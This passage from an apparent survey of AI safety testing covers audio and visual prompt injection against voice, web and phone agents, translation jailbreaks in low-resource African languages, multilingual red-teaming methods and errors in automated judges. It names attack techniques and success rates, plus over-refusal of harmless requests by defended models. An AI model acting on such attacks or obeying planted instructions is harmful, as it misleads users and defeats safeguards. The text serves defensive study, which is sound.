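The replies in the last column would count as passes in an ordinary attack success rate. GPT-realtime-2 had the lowest rate of unsafe replies, but about one reply in ten was harmless only because the model hadn't understood the request. An update that improved its speech comprehension could make some of those replies unsafe. The problem could easily be worse in a language that a model barely understands, where a low attack success rate might be very weak evidence of safety.

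Savoldi and colleagues chose languages that current models handle well, so their figures can't be applied to Hausa or Swahili. Many people mix languages within a sentence. According to *SpeechJBB*, which tests this kind of speech, earlier studies hadn't examined it as a way to jailbreak audio models.

Better recordings are hard to get. Only half of the RedVox volunteers let the researchers publish their recordings, even though the volunteers work in the field and support the research. In a survey afterwards, 61.5 percent said they would be uncomfortable releasing recordings of themselves saying harmful things. More than half said speaking the words made them feel more responsible than writing them would. Many also worried that someone might recognise their voice, and some had trouble finding a private place to record.

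One solution would be to keep the recordings private and have developers submit their models for testing. Savoldi and colleagues considered this, but they didn't have the long-term funding it would need.

### Voice agents and agents that read screens

Hostile audio can make an agent take harmful actions, not just give a bad reply. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) tests recordings in which hostile speech overlaps with a user's request to an agent. This is indirect prompt injection through sound, because the user has done nothing wrong. The researchers compared the agent's actions with and without the hostile speech in an isolated environment they built with more than 50 tools. They caution that a dangerous tool call in this environment doesn't prove that every real product would carry it out.

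Other tests have looked at how voice agents handle ordinary spoken commands. The survey *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (2026) describes one called Audio2Tool, which covers cars, smart homes and wearable devices. Its commands include requests that take several turns and ones where the speaker corrects a mistake. Missing a correction can be unsafe even without an attacker. For example, a bank's phone assistant that misses a caller's "no, the other account" could use the wrong account for a transfer.

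The evidence is stronger for agents that read screens. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested two kinds in November. Computer-use agents see only a screenshot and click on a position in it. Browser-use agents also get a list of the page's buttons and fields. For each kind, the researchers made 180 pages by combining ten websites, six pop-ups and three harmful outcomes: entering text on a fake sign-in page, granting a permission and downloading a file.

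The pop-ups look like ordinary website notices. The danger is in the address the button leads to, which doesn't appear in the screenshot, so a filter or judge that examines only the screenshot lacks the most important evidence. Zhang and colleagues scored the attacks from page addresses, the agent's actions and logs of its requests to the website. They also recorded how far each attack got, from reaching the attacker's page to completing the harmful action.

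In tests, an automated attacker that knew how each defence worked could revise a pop-up over ten rounds, using the defended agent's responses. Its attacks succeeded about 92 percent of the time on average, across 10 defence set-ups for computer-use agents and 11 for browser-use agents. Few real attackers would get that much feedback from their target, so the 92 percent figure doesn't measure how often a random pop-up would work. But pop-ups that worked against one agent also worked unchanged against others, so an attacker could practise on a different agent first.

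Phone agents have the same problem. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes a system that inserts hostile content into app screens in places where other users can post. All five agents in the study were vulnerable. The more realistic screens were no more likely to fool them, so a defence can't rely on spotting pictures that look wrong. The ten apps were mainly in English. The researchers didn't measure how often the agents made mistakes on clean screens, so some of the apparently successful attacks may have been ordinary misreadings.

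The measured success rate also depends on which stage of an attack testers score. *AgentHijack* (2026) tested trained image patches on web pages viewed by desktop agents. The patches often changed the model's output, but many of those attacks then failed because the surrounding software couldn't turn the output into a valid command or the command didn't run. Some still had real effects on the test computers. A tester who scored only those effects could miss a weakness in the model that would lead to successful attacks if the surrounding software were better.

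### Defences and their costs

Yang and colleagues trained SALMONN-Guard to inspect speech, other sounds and text together. They made it by training Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open model, on about 10,000 examples of the three kinds of recording in SACRED-Bench. SALMONN-Guard failed on 11.3 percent of the benchmark, compared with 66.75 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper's summary gives the guard's figure as about 20 percent, but its detailed results add up to 11.3 percent.

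| Recording | Gemini 2.5 Pro | SALMONN-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping speech | 37.3% | 12.9% |
| Harmful background sound | 88.6% | 5.2% |
| Conversation | 63.9% | 14.1% |

This compares two models working separately. If a company put the guard in front of Gemini, an attack would have to get past both, so the combined rate on this benchmark should be no higher than the guard's.

SALMONN-Guard had an advantage because these recordings were so similar to its training data, although the researchers drew the test requests from different sources. It also held two older kinds of audio attack, neither of which was in its training data, to success rates of 0 and 3 percent. It raised no false alarms on the 400 harmless recordings, but those contained nothing harmful at all, so they don't show whether the guard would block a crime drama or a news report about a bombing.

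The researchers tested the guard on fixed attacks, without an attacker who could look for a way around it. Feng and colleagues' results for another guard, VoiceShield, show why that matters. VoiceShield cut the success rate of plainly spoken jailbreaks from 17.6 to 0.4 percent. When the attacker could try 20 variations of the voice, it barely helped:

| Defence | Average, plain requests and five attacks | Best of 20 voices | Harmless requests refused |
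|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 45.8% | 17.1% |
| VoiceShield | 16.5% | 44.1% | 30.7% |
| Safety instructions in the system prompt | 6.4% | 9.8% | 46.1% |

Safety instructions in the system prompt worked much better and need no extra model, but they made the ten models refuse almost half of the harmless requests. Without any defence, the models refused 17 percent of them, which suggests that many of these requests touched on sensitive subjects. An ordinary caller asking about a balance would therefore probably be refused less often. A bank could test this by running the same defence on recordings of its own customers' calls, with their permission.

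## Jailbreaks and testing in low-resource languages

In 2023, an attacker could often get past GPT-4's safeguards using only Google Translate. Yong, Menghini and Bach (*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, 2023) translated 520 harmful English requests into twelve other languages, sent them to the model and translated the replies back. GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1 percent of the requests in English and 79 percent in low-resource languages.

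The 79 percent combines four languages. The researchers counted a request as successful if GPT-4 complied with it in any of the four, and no single language came close to that figure:

| Language | Complied | Refused | Unclear reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0% |

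On average, a request in any one of the four low-resource languages succeeded 35 percent of the time. The combined figure is still a reasonable measure of the danger, because an attacker can easily try all four. The extra tries don't explain the gap with better-resourced languages, because combining Mandarin, Arabic, Italian and Hindi in the same way gave a success rate of only 11 percent.

Simply translating a harmful request works much less well on most newer models. *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, May 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 47 harmful requests in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful replies to more than 10 percent of the requests in any language, and its highest rate was 17.4 percent, in Zulu.

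Those models are fairly old too. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests released in June, covered 16 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8. The average attack success rate, meaning the share of replies that were harmful, was only slightly higher in African languages (17.2 percent) than in English (15.8 percent). But refusals fell from 78.1 percent in English to 62.7 percent in African languages, and most of that drop was made up by replies that were neither refusals nor harmful.

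The average also hides some models that still comply with many translated requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied 2 percent of the time in English and 58 percent when requests were translated directly into Yoruba, which is worse than GPT-4's result in Zulu. The larger Claude Opus 4.8 complied only 7 percent of the time in Yoruba, so a company that uses the cheaper model can't rely on tests of the flagship.

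### Why refusals weaken outside English

A model learns languages early in training, from a huge amount of text. It learns to refuse harmful requests later, from a much smaller set of examples that are mostly in English. Yong and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had learned enough Zulu to help with a harmful request, but that its safety training hadn't carried over to Zulu. They couldn't confirm this because OpenAI doesn't publish the training data.

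If this explanation is right, the languages a model handles worst aren't necessarily the most dangerous, because a model that can barely interpret a request can't give much harmful help. GPT-4 complied less often in Guarani than in Zulu, but it refused only 18 percent of the Guarani requests. Often it just named the language or translated the request into English.

Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies in August and found that most attribute weaker safety in these languages to uneven language coverage in pretraining. Safety training mainly helps in languages the model already handles well, so adding Hausa refusals to a model with poor Hausa may achieve little. Training the model on more Hausa text can also weaken its refusals, since one of the studies found that training on a new language can have this effect even when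 the text is harmless.

Some safety training carries over to other languages. The review cites research that found a similar internal signal for refusal across several languages, so a model may be able to refuse in a language with few safety examples if it understands the request.

Amharic uses the Ge'ez script, which language models split into many more pieces than they do Latin letters. Akinode and colleagues suspect this is why models misunderstood Amharic more often than Hausa, even though the two languages have similar amounts of training material.

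Weaker results outside English may also come from the filters that commercial products often use to check messages before or after the model handles them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, writes in its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that it is unclear whether the models, the filters or both are responsible. It recommends testing the model and the finished product separately to find out which one needs fixing.

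### What a translated test can lose

Suppose the bank wants to test its assistant in Hausa, but nobody on the team speaks it. The team can write a request in English, machine-translate it, send it to the assistant, translate the reply back and have a judge score the English version. PyRIT and garak make roughly this process possible, but each step can change the result.

English speakers who write test prompts are more likely to ask for another customer's balance than to think of a local scam, so the test is limited even before it is translated.

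Machine translation may change the meaning of a request. For example, it could translate "balance" as the ability to stand upright, and the assistant would reply with harmless advice about exercise. Akinode and colleagues had native speakers correct machine translations into seven African languages and log errors in categories that included wrong meanings, untranslated words, and dropped or invented content. They couldn't use Google Translate for Yoruba because it doesn't reliably keep the marks that distinguish one word from another. Commercial language models weren't a good substitute because they often refused to translate harmful requests.

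Machine translation can also mix up similar languages. In a joint test by several governments' AI institutes, machine translations into Cantonese often slipped into Mandarin, and a native speaker had to rewrite much of the text (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*).

A team with no speakers of a language can check a translation by translating it back into English and comparing the result with the original. Marx and Dunaiski measured this similarity with three scores and kept only the requests that scored more than one standard deviation above their language's average on all three. This left 47 of 314 single requests and 55 of 537 conversations. The filter removes many bad translations, but requests that translate easily may be simpler or more direct than the rest. Translating back can also hide a mistake. If the software turns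 "balance" into the wrong Hausa word and then turns that word back into "balance", the score will be perfect.

Even when a prompt is translated correctly, the model may answer a different question. Yong and colleagues found that when a request for hacking code used the word "script", GPT-4 sometimes interpreted it as the script of a play. Other replies repeated phrases or made no sense.

Translating a nonsensical reply back into English can make it look coherent. In the governments' test, a model answered a Telugu question about a man's family with text that a Telugu speaker called incomprehensible. The estimated English translation reads like a short biography of a film star. An English-speaking judge reading it would conclude that the model had invented some facts, when it had actually failed to write coherent Telugu.

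Finally, the judge has to recognise a refusal. Vij and colleagues note that replies in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tend to avoid a blunt no because it would be impolite. A rule that searches for the equivalent of "I can't help with that" would miss many of these refusals. Judges also mistake harmful replies for safe ones. When the judge model in this test disagreed with human reviewers, it had usually accepted a reply that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help.

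Small losses add up. Suppose that the translation, the back-translation and the verdict are each right 90 percent of the time, and that their errors are independent. The share of tests that come through all three intact is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73 percent

Translation errors also tend to make the assistant look safer in Hausa than it is, because an attack that would have worked usually fails when the request is garbled.

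Native speakers can fix much of this at a modest price. Akinode and colleagues paid $0.50 per corrected prompt, or about $350 per language before they added prompts that mix languages. Correcting a translation took four to six minutes, or seven to ten if the speaker also had to adapt the request to local conditions.

### Jailbroken, refused or deflected

Most jailbreak tests have two outcomes, success and failure, but Akinode and colleagues use three. A reply is jailbroken if it gives the harmful help, refused if it clearly declines, and deflected if it does neither, usually because the model seems to have misunderstood the request.

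To see why this matters, imagine that testers send the bank's assistant 100 harmful prompts in Hausa. It is jailbroken by 30, refuses 20 and deflects 50. The attack success rate is

30 ÷ 100 = 30 percent

But among the prompts that the assistant either answered or refused, the rate is

30 ÷ (30 + 20) = 60 percent

Now suppose the developer improves the assistant's Hausa so that it understands all 100 prompts. The new ASR can't be predicted from the original 30 percent alone. It will double to 60 percent if the assistant complies with the 50 newly understood prompts at the same rate as the others, stay at 30 percent if it refuses them all, and reach 80 percent if it complies with them all.

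Real results show the same problem. For six languages, three native speakers labelled the replies of five models to the same 50 harmful prompts, and the researchers took the majority verdict. The last column leaves out the deflections, as in the second calculation:

| Language | Jailbroken | Refused | Deflected | Jailbroken, as a share of answered or refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 21.6% | 15.2% | 63.2% | 59% |
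| Igbo | 22.0% | 26.8% | 51.2% | 45% |
| Swahili | 29.2% | 61.6% | 9.2% | 32% |
| Yoruba | 34.4% | 26.8% | 38.8% | 56% |
| Chichewa | 41.6% | 36.4% | 22.0% | 53% |
| Hausa | 47.6% | 42.8% | 9.6% | 53% |

Amharic is the least safe of the six languages when deflections are excluded, although it has the lowest ASR when they are included. Swahili looks worse than Amharic in the first column only because the models understood it. The Amharic figures are also the least reliable, since all three speakers gave different labels to 14 percent of the replies.

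A deflection isn't always a misunderstanding. The judge's instructions also count evasive replies, and Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 22 percent of harmful prompts in English, which it certainly understands. These are the judge's results for some of the models, over all the harmful prompts that didn't mix languages. The African figures average six languages:

| Model | Jailbroken, English | Jailbroken, African | Refused, English | Refused, African | Deflected, English | Deflected, African |
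|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% | 9.3% | 90.7% | 83.1% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9% | 7.5% | 80.7% | 79.9% | 8.4% | 12.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% | 32.6% | 81.0% | 43.4% | 5.0% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% | 2.4% | 76.0% | 53.6% | 21.9% | 44.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.7% | 10.7% | 93.4% | 68.4% | 1.9% | 20.9% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 11.4% | 18.5% | 83.0% | 61.1% | 5.6% | 20.4% |

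Harmless prompts help separate evasion from confusion, because a model has less reason to evade them. DeepSeek 3.2 deflected 11 percent of harmless prompts in English, 16 percent in Swahili and 47 percent in Amharic, and the difference seems to come from a failure to understand the prompts.

The effect of better comprehension on jailbreaks seems to vary by model. On Amharic prompts written for African settings, Grok 4.3 deflected 27 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for Grok 3, and its share of jailbroken replies was higher, at 18 percent compared with 13. But when the researchers mixed English words into the prompts, as bilingual speakers often do, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer deflections and fewer jailbroken replies, apparently because it understood the prompts better and refused more of them.

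The judge for these tests was GPT-4.1, which struggled with some of the same languages as the targets. It agreed with the native speakers on 80 percent of the Swahili replies but only 57 percent of the Amharic ones. Two newer judges, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Opus 5, raised average agreement across the six languages from 65 percent to just under 70. Because the judges make so many errors, small differences between models in the table mean little, though a sample of human verdicts can help correct these errors.

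### Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, October 2026) separated harm from understanding in another way. Two native speakers per language scored whether each reply was harmful and, independently, whether the model had understood the prompt. A third person settled disagreements.

The researchers compiled 400 openly harmful prompts in English, 100 each on hate speech, harmful instructions, political manipulation and cultural stereotypes. They adapted 172 from existing datasets and wrote the other 228 to cover Nigerian situations missing from those datasets. A native speaker translated all 400 into Nigerian Pidgin, which draws heavily on English. A linguist corrected machine translations into Yoruba.

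| Model | Refused, English | Refused, Yoruba | ASR, English | ASR, Yoruba | ASR, Pidgin | Understood, Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69% | 55% | 13% | 6% | 12% | 92% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 47% | 1% | 18% | 41% | 23% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 0% | 16% | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Aya 101 | 5% | 0% | 60% | 25% | 48% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 0% | 34% | 11% | 46% | 8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 34% | 1% | 13% | 1% | 28% | 8% |

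Qwen3 32B had the lowest attack success rate in Yoruba, but it understood only 8 percent of the prompts. In Pidgin, where it understood 87 percent, its attack success rate was 28 percent, about twice the rate in English. A company that tested it only in Yoruba could have concluded that its safeguards worked well in Nigeria.

GPT-4o Mini, by contrast, understood most of the Yoruba prompts and refused almost none of them. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood even more and still refused over half, so good comprehension doesn't have to make a model less safe. Training on many languages isn't enough to achieve both. Cohere built Aya 101 for 101 languages, including Yoruba, but it understood little Yoruba and had the highest attack success rate in English.

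Some of the comprehension scores are odd. The annotators judged that GPT-4o Mini understood 50 percent of the English prompts and 72 percent of the Yoruba ones, which is hard to believe. It refused 47 percent of the English prompts, so the annotators may have scored many refusals as failures to understand. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to more Yoruba prompts than it understood, perhaps because it sometimes repeated a prompt word for word, and repeating an insult can be harmful.

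Each figure in the table comes from a sample of about 120 replies, so GPT-4o Mini's true ASR in Yoruba could be anywhere from about 32 to 50 percent. The models are also old for a study from late 2026, so the study is better evidence about how to measure safety in Yoruba than about what the latest models would do.

### Native speakers in longer conversations

All these tests used single messages. Marx and Dunaiski also tested multi-turn conversations, and the attacks still worked. With machine translation, the share of conversations that ended in harm ranged across models from 60 to 78.2 percent in Afrikaans and from 41.8 to 70.9 percent in Swahili. In English, it ranged from 52.7 to 83.6 percent. These rates are high partly because the conversations came from a dataset of successful jailbreaks.

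The software sent the messages in a fixed order, whatever the model replied. The researchers then asked native speakers to correct the opening message and continue the conversation themselves, with up to ten messages in total. The speakers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok.

| Language | Fixed messages | Native speakers | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | +15.3 |
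| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | +20.0 |
| Swahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | +1.0 |
| Zulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | +12.7 |
| Xhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | +12.3 |

Marx and Dunaiski conclude that poor translation was the critical factor holding the attacks back. The English results make this doubtful, because people improved on the English messages by 15 points, slightly more than in Zulu or Xhosa, even though those messages were never translated. People's ability to react to the model's replies could therefore account for the whole gain in Zulu and Xhosa.

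Translation quality correlated strongly with success. But the software translates worst in languages with little text, which models also understand worst, so the correlation can't separate the effect of poor translation from that of poor understanding. Testing the native speakers' corrected messages in a fixed order would have helped.

Success rates also varied widely between speakers, from 29 to 79 percent among the three Zulu speakers and from 37 to 74 percent among the three Xhosa speakers. The Swahili result comes from one person. A company that hires a single native speaker could get a very misleading figure, because a fluent speaker can do the test without being good at attacking models.

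### Harms that translation doesn't reach

Even a perfect translation of an English test covers only the harms in the original, so it can miss local ones. The Frontier Model Forum therefore distinguishes weaknesses that come from language, such as a filter that can't process Hausa, from those that come from culture, such as a model that doesn't recognise a local slur. A model can pass a test for one kind of weakness and still fail a test for the other.

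Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-OSS-20B, answering in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. An American test set probably wouldn't mention those products. The prompts written for TukaBench cover mob justice, mobile-money fraud and scams that spread through religious channels. In Anyanwu and colleagues' study, the prompts about cultural stereotypes had the highest success rate in Pidgin, at 44 percent. Many of those replies would look harmless to someone who didn't know the stereotypes.

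TukaBench makes it possible to compare the effects of language and local content. It includes 100 harmful requests from an existing English benchmark in direct translation. It also has versions of the same requests that native speakers adapted with African places, institutions and situations, and both sets exist in English too. These are the success rates for five models, with the African figures averaged over all seven languages:

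| Model | Original, English | Original, African languages | Adapted, English | Adapted, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3% | 15% | 23% | 28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1% | 3% | 7% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 4% | 11% | 8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 32% | 17% | 38% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 19% | 12% | 20% |

For GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, adding local content in English raised the success rate more than translating the original requests did. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek 3.2, translation had the larger effect. Someone who only translated the original requests would have found most of DeepSeek's failures but only about a quarter of GPT-5.2's.

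This suggests that a bank planning to open in Nigeria could start cheaply by having Nigerian staff write tests about local fraud in English, which the staff and the bank's existing judge can both read. These tests wouldn't replace tests in Hausa or Yoruba, but they could reveal some local failures before the bank pays for translation.

Adapting a request can change its meaning, so the comparison is imperfect. In one example, a request for a guide to cheating in exams became a question about how schools in a particular country cheat. A journalist might ask that question, and a model could reasonably answer it. Some of the higher success rates may come from adapted requests that are less clearly harmful.

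A language can also be too broad a target for testing. In the governments' joint test, Canadian reviewers assessed Cantonese prompts that a translator had adapted for Hong Kong, and some of the prompts no longer tested anything harmful under Canadian law. Swahili is surely too broad as well, since people speak it in several countries with different laws, banks and elections.

People from the region can supply missing tests. The Frontier Model Forum describes a challenge in which Singapore's government brought together more than 350 participants from nine Asian countries, who got models to produce over 1,000 stereotypes in regional languages. Testing for specialised dangers, such as biological weapons, requires knowledge of the language and scientific expertise, and few people have both. Testers also can't safely send such material through an ordinary translation service.

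### How much evidence there is

Lemofouet and colleagues reviewed 50 papers, selected from about 1,500, that studied model safety in several languages or in low-resource ones. They conclude that safeguards remain weaker outside the major languages and that researchers still build most tests by translating English ones. They name only three benchmarks for African languages, which cover refusals in West African languages, compliance with written policies, and truthfulness. There are more tests for South and Southeast Asian languages.

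The review includes only studies published in English, so it probably misses work by local researchers. It also groups languages by region, which can hide large differences between them, such as those between Amharic and Swahili. It repeats the 79 percent figure for GPT-4 without mentioning that the figure combines four languages. The review also shares several authors with the Yoruba and Pidgin study, so the two aren't fully independent.

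The evidence in the review supports translation more as a defence than as a way to write tests. In one of the studies, software that translated messages into English before checking them for abuse did better than multilingual classifiers in most low-resource languages. A company could therefore use machine translation in its filter and still need native speakers to test it.

The Frontier Model Forum estimates that even among the larger benchmarks, most cover only 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. It suggests dividing languages into tiers, with full tests for the most important, simpler tests for others and a minimum safety check for the rest. Jailbreak testing has to cover a wider range of languages, because an attacker can choose any language the model understands, even if none of the product's customers speak it.

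### Joint tests by governments

Governments have an advantage in this testing because their institutes can call on native speakers. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led a joint multilingual test, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea took part. Vij and colleagues describe the results.

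The institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages, including French, Mandarin, Swahili, Telugu and Farsi. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. People who knew each language then reviewed the replies and checked the verdicts of a judge model.

Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, within about 10 to 15 percent of the English results. The main exception was jailbreaks, where at least one of the models handled only about half of the prompts acceptably in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. Japanese and Korean are not low-resource languages, so plenty of training text in a language evidently doesn't guarantee good safeguards.

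The Korean reviewers looked at 127 cases where a model's response to an attack really differed between Korean and English. The attack succeeded only in Korean in 98 cases and only in English in 29. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in their best non-English language, by about 8 and 14 percentage points.

The judge's verdicts differed from the human reviewers' on more than 5 percent of replies in six of the ten languages, including 18.9 percent in Japanese and 15 percent in Telugu. Four Korean reviewers also often disagreed with each other, and some changed their minds when they saw the same reply again. Most languages had few reviewers, and the main results come from a single run, so small differences between languages may disappear with more reviewers or repeated runs.

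*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later exercise that extended this work to agents. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the exercise was the third in a series, after tests in November 2024 and February 2025. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in English and eight other languages. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, while in others the request was innocent but a file contained hostile instructions or a password that the agent shouldn't pass on.

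The institutes had to translate the test environment as well as the requests. The tasks were fairly easy to translate, but the tools were harder because they consist of code. The participants decided to follow the usual coding practice in each language as far as possible. An agent at a Kenyan bank, for example, might read a customer's complaint in Swahili, then call a function with an English name. A test entirely in Swahili would miss failures that occur only when the two languages are mixed.

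Native speakers reviewed everything the agent did, including its tool calls, and scored whether its output made sense and whether its actions matched what it said. An agent passed a task with planted instructions only if it ignored or refused them without also refusing the user's innocent request. If a technical failure made it impossible to tell whether the agent would have behaved safely, reviewers could mark the result not applicable instead of counting it as a pass.

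Of the 158 tasks in this part, 148 came from existing datasets originally in English. Kenya's institute wrote the other ten, which cover fraud such as phishing and impersonation, and built the tools to run them.

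## Errors in automated scoring

Native speakers can review a few thousand replies, but an automated test can produce hundreds of thousands, so software has to score most of them. Its mistakes directly affect the attack success rate.

### What each kind of judge can see

The simplest judge searches the reply for particular words. It takes almost no compute, and anyone can check why it reached a verdict, but it ignores context. Brokman and colleagues found one that treated any reply containing the word "unethical" as a refusal, even when the reply offered to produce unethical content. Another judge missed a successful attack because the model left out a colon.

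A classifier trained on replies that people labelled harmful or harmless can recognise harm in wording that was not in its training examples. It is less accurate when a reply is very different from those examples, as many replies to attacks are. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a classifier that flagged replies containing only an end-of-text marker. The bank would also have to retrain a classifier to make it treat disclosing a balance as a violation of the bank's rules.

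A language model acting as a judge can apply the bank's rules, because testers write them into its instructions, but it can also misapply them. In one of Brokman and colleagues' examples, the target's reply contained both a refusal and a harmful answer. The judge identified the harmful part but rated the whole reply safe because it contained a refusal. Another judge counted a plain refusal to help with hacking as a successful attack, because a second model had added an irrelevant requirement that the target offer users a way to report problems.

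Even a good judge can make scoring errors when it receives only part of an interaction. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) describes a judge that reads only the last reply in a conversation, so it can miss harm that the target spreads over several replies. It matched the majority of three experts on 98 of 100 conversations, but the experts also scored only the last reply, so the comparison couldn't reveal those misses. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) tests cases where the safe answer to speech depends on who is speaking, how and where. A judge that gets only a transcript can't use the sound of the voice to detect, for example, that the speaker is a child.

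A check of the system's state can show what changed, such as whether money left the account, but it misses any secrets the agent reveals in conversation. It avoids the problem in Red Hat's evaluation, where a language model's verdicts disagreed with the database more than half the time. But as *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) points out, it doesn't cover how the agent reached the final state. An agent that pays the right supplier after guessing a colleague's password would pass. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) combines the two approaches by giving a language model the agent's log and a list of database changes.

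### Fujitsu's 2024 comparison

Brokman and colleagues at Fujitsu were the first to measure how often red-teaming scanners misjudge attacks. In the second half of 2024, they ran garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval against Llama 3 8B, Command R, Mistral Small and GPT-4o, using about 5,000 prompts. They labelled more than a thousand replies by hand and compared their labels with the scanners' verdicts.

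The highest error rate was garak's, at 37 percent. It seems to have involved attacks on Command R that exploit social biases or get the model to continue a harmful text. garak reported that 23 percent of these attacks succeeded, with a margin of error of 26 percentage points. The test used version 0.9 of the scanner, so the figure is weak evidence of how garak performs today.

The researchers concluded that PyRIT's language-model judges were the most reliable, but the published figures make this ranking doubtful. Half of PyRIT's margins of error are 0.2 percent or lower, including two for a set of 20 prompts, where a single wrong verdict would amount to 5 percent. These may be fractions printed as percentages, in which case 0.2 percent should read 20 percent.

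### Newer measurements

Researchers have since checked judges on speech, images and agent logs by having people label a sample of the same material. *JALMBench* (2025) covers attacks on 12 audio models, *DailySafe* (2026) covers everyday conversations that include images, and *LPS-Bench* (2026) and *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) cover agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports results from the governments' joint test of agents in several languages.

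| Study | What the judge scored | Labelled sample | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *JALMBench* | Replies to harmful audio | 180 | 98% |
| *DailySafe* | Conversations with images | 300 | 90% |
| *SpeechJBB* | Replies to speech, some of it in mixed languages | 180 | 85% |
| *LPS-Bench* | Agent logs, with a safety rule for each case | 210 | 96% |
| *ForesightSafety-SAGE* | Agent logs | 128 | 85% |
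| *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* | Agent logs in several languages | 156 tasks per language and model | 59–85% |

The samples for *LPS-Bench* and *ForesightSafety-SAGE* leave out logs on which the human reviewers disagreed. Reviewers agreed on 97 percent of the logs in *LPS-Bench*, where each case had its own written rule, but on only 80 percent in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*. A specific rule probably helps both human reviewers and automated judges.

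In the joint test, the two automated judges disagreed with human reviewers most often in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The judges were usually too lenient, though in Mandarin both were stricter than the human reviewers. The judges classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Judges also passed agents that had started a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, while human reviewers counted this behavior as a failure.

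For non-English text, some results are much better. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports average agreement above 92 percent across ten languages. Other studies use Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports kappas of 0.81 to 0.84 for safe-or-unsafe verdicts in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports about 0.64 across 12 South Asian languages, but its judge had to choose among four labels, which is harder.

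The amount of training text in a language doesn't fully predict the judge's errors. In the governments' earlier chat test, Vij and colleagues found that the judge disagreed with people on 10.6 percent of replies in Mandarin, 8.9 percent in Farsi and 8.3 percent in French.

Some studies check an automated judge only by comparing its total number of unsafe replies with the total from human reviewers, which can hide mistakes. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), people called 136 of 300 replies unsafe and the judge called 150 unsafe. The judge would have reached the same total if it had missed 40 unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 54 safe ones. The same study had two judges score one model's replies in ten languages. They marked 30 and 23 percent of the Swahili replies as invalid, compared with none in English,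 so a large share of the Swahili test did not measure safety.

A judge can also agree with people most of the time and still be useless. If 5 percent of attacks succeed, a judge that never flags anything will agree with people 95 percent of the time. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) therefore also reports F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a judge finds most of the successful attacks without raising many false alarms. On a set where 21 percent of replies were jailbroken, plain language-model judges had F1 scores between 0.07 and 0.58, depending on the model.

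LLM judges can give different verdicts on the same reply when it is translated into another language. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, translated replies into five languages and gave every version to six judges. The judges were fairly consistent on violence and similar harms but less so on advice in regulated fields such as finance. For the advice replies, Claude Haiku 4.5's safety verdicts matched across languages only about 80 percent of the time. The researchers used machine translation, so some verdicts may have changed because the translation altered the meaning.

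### How judge errors change the attack success rate

A judge's sensitivity is the share of successful attacks that it marks as successful. Its false-positive rate is the share of failed attacks that it marks as successful. On average, a test will report

observed rate = (true rate × sensitivity) + ((1 − true rate) × false-positive rate)

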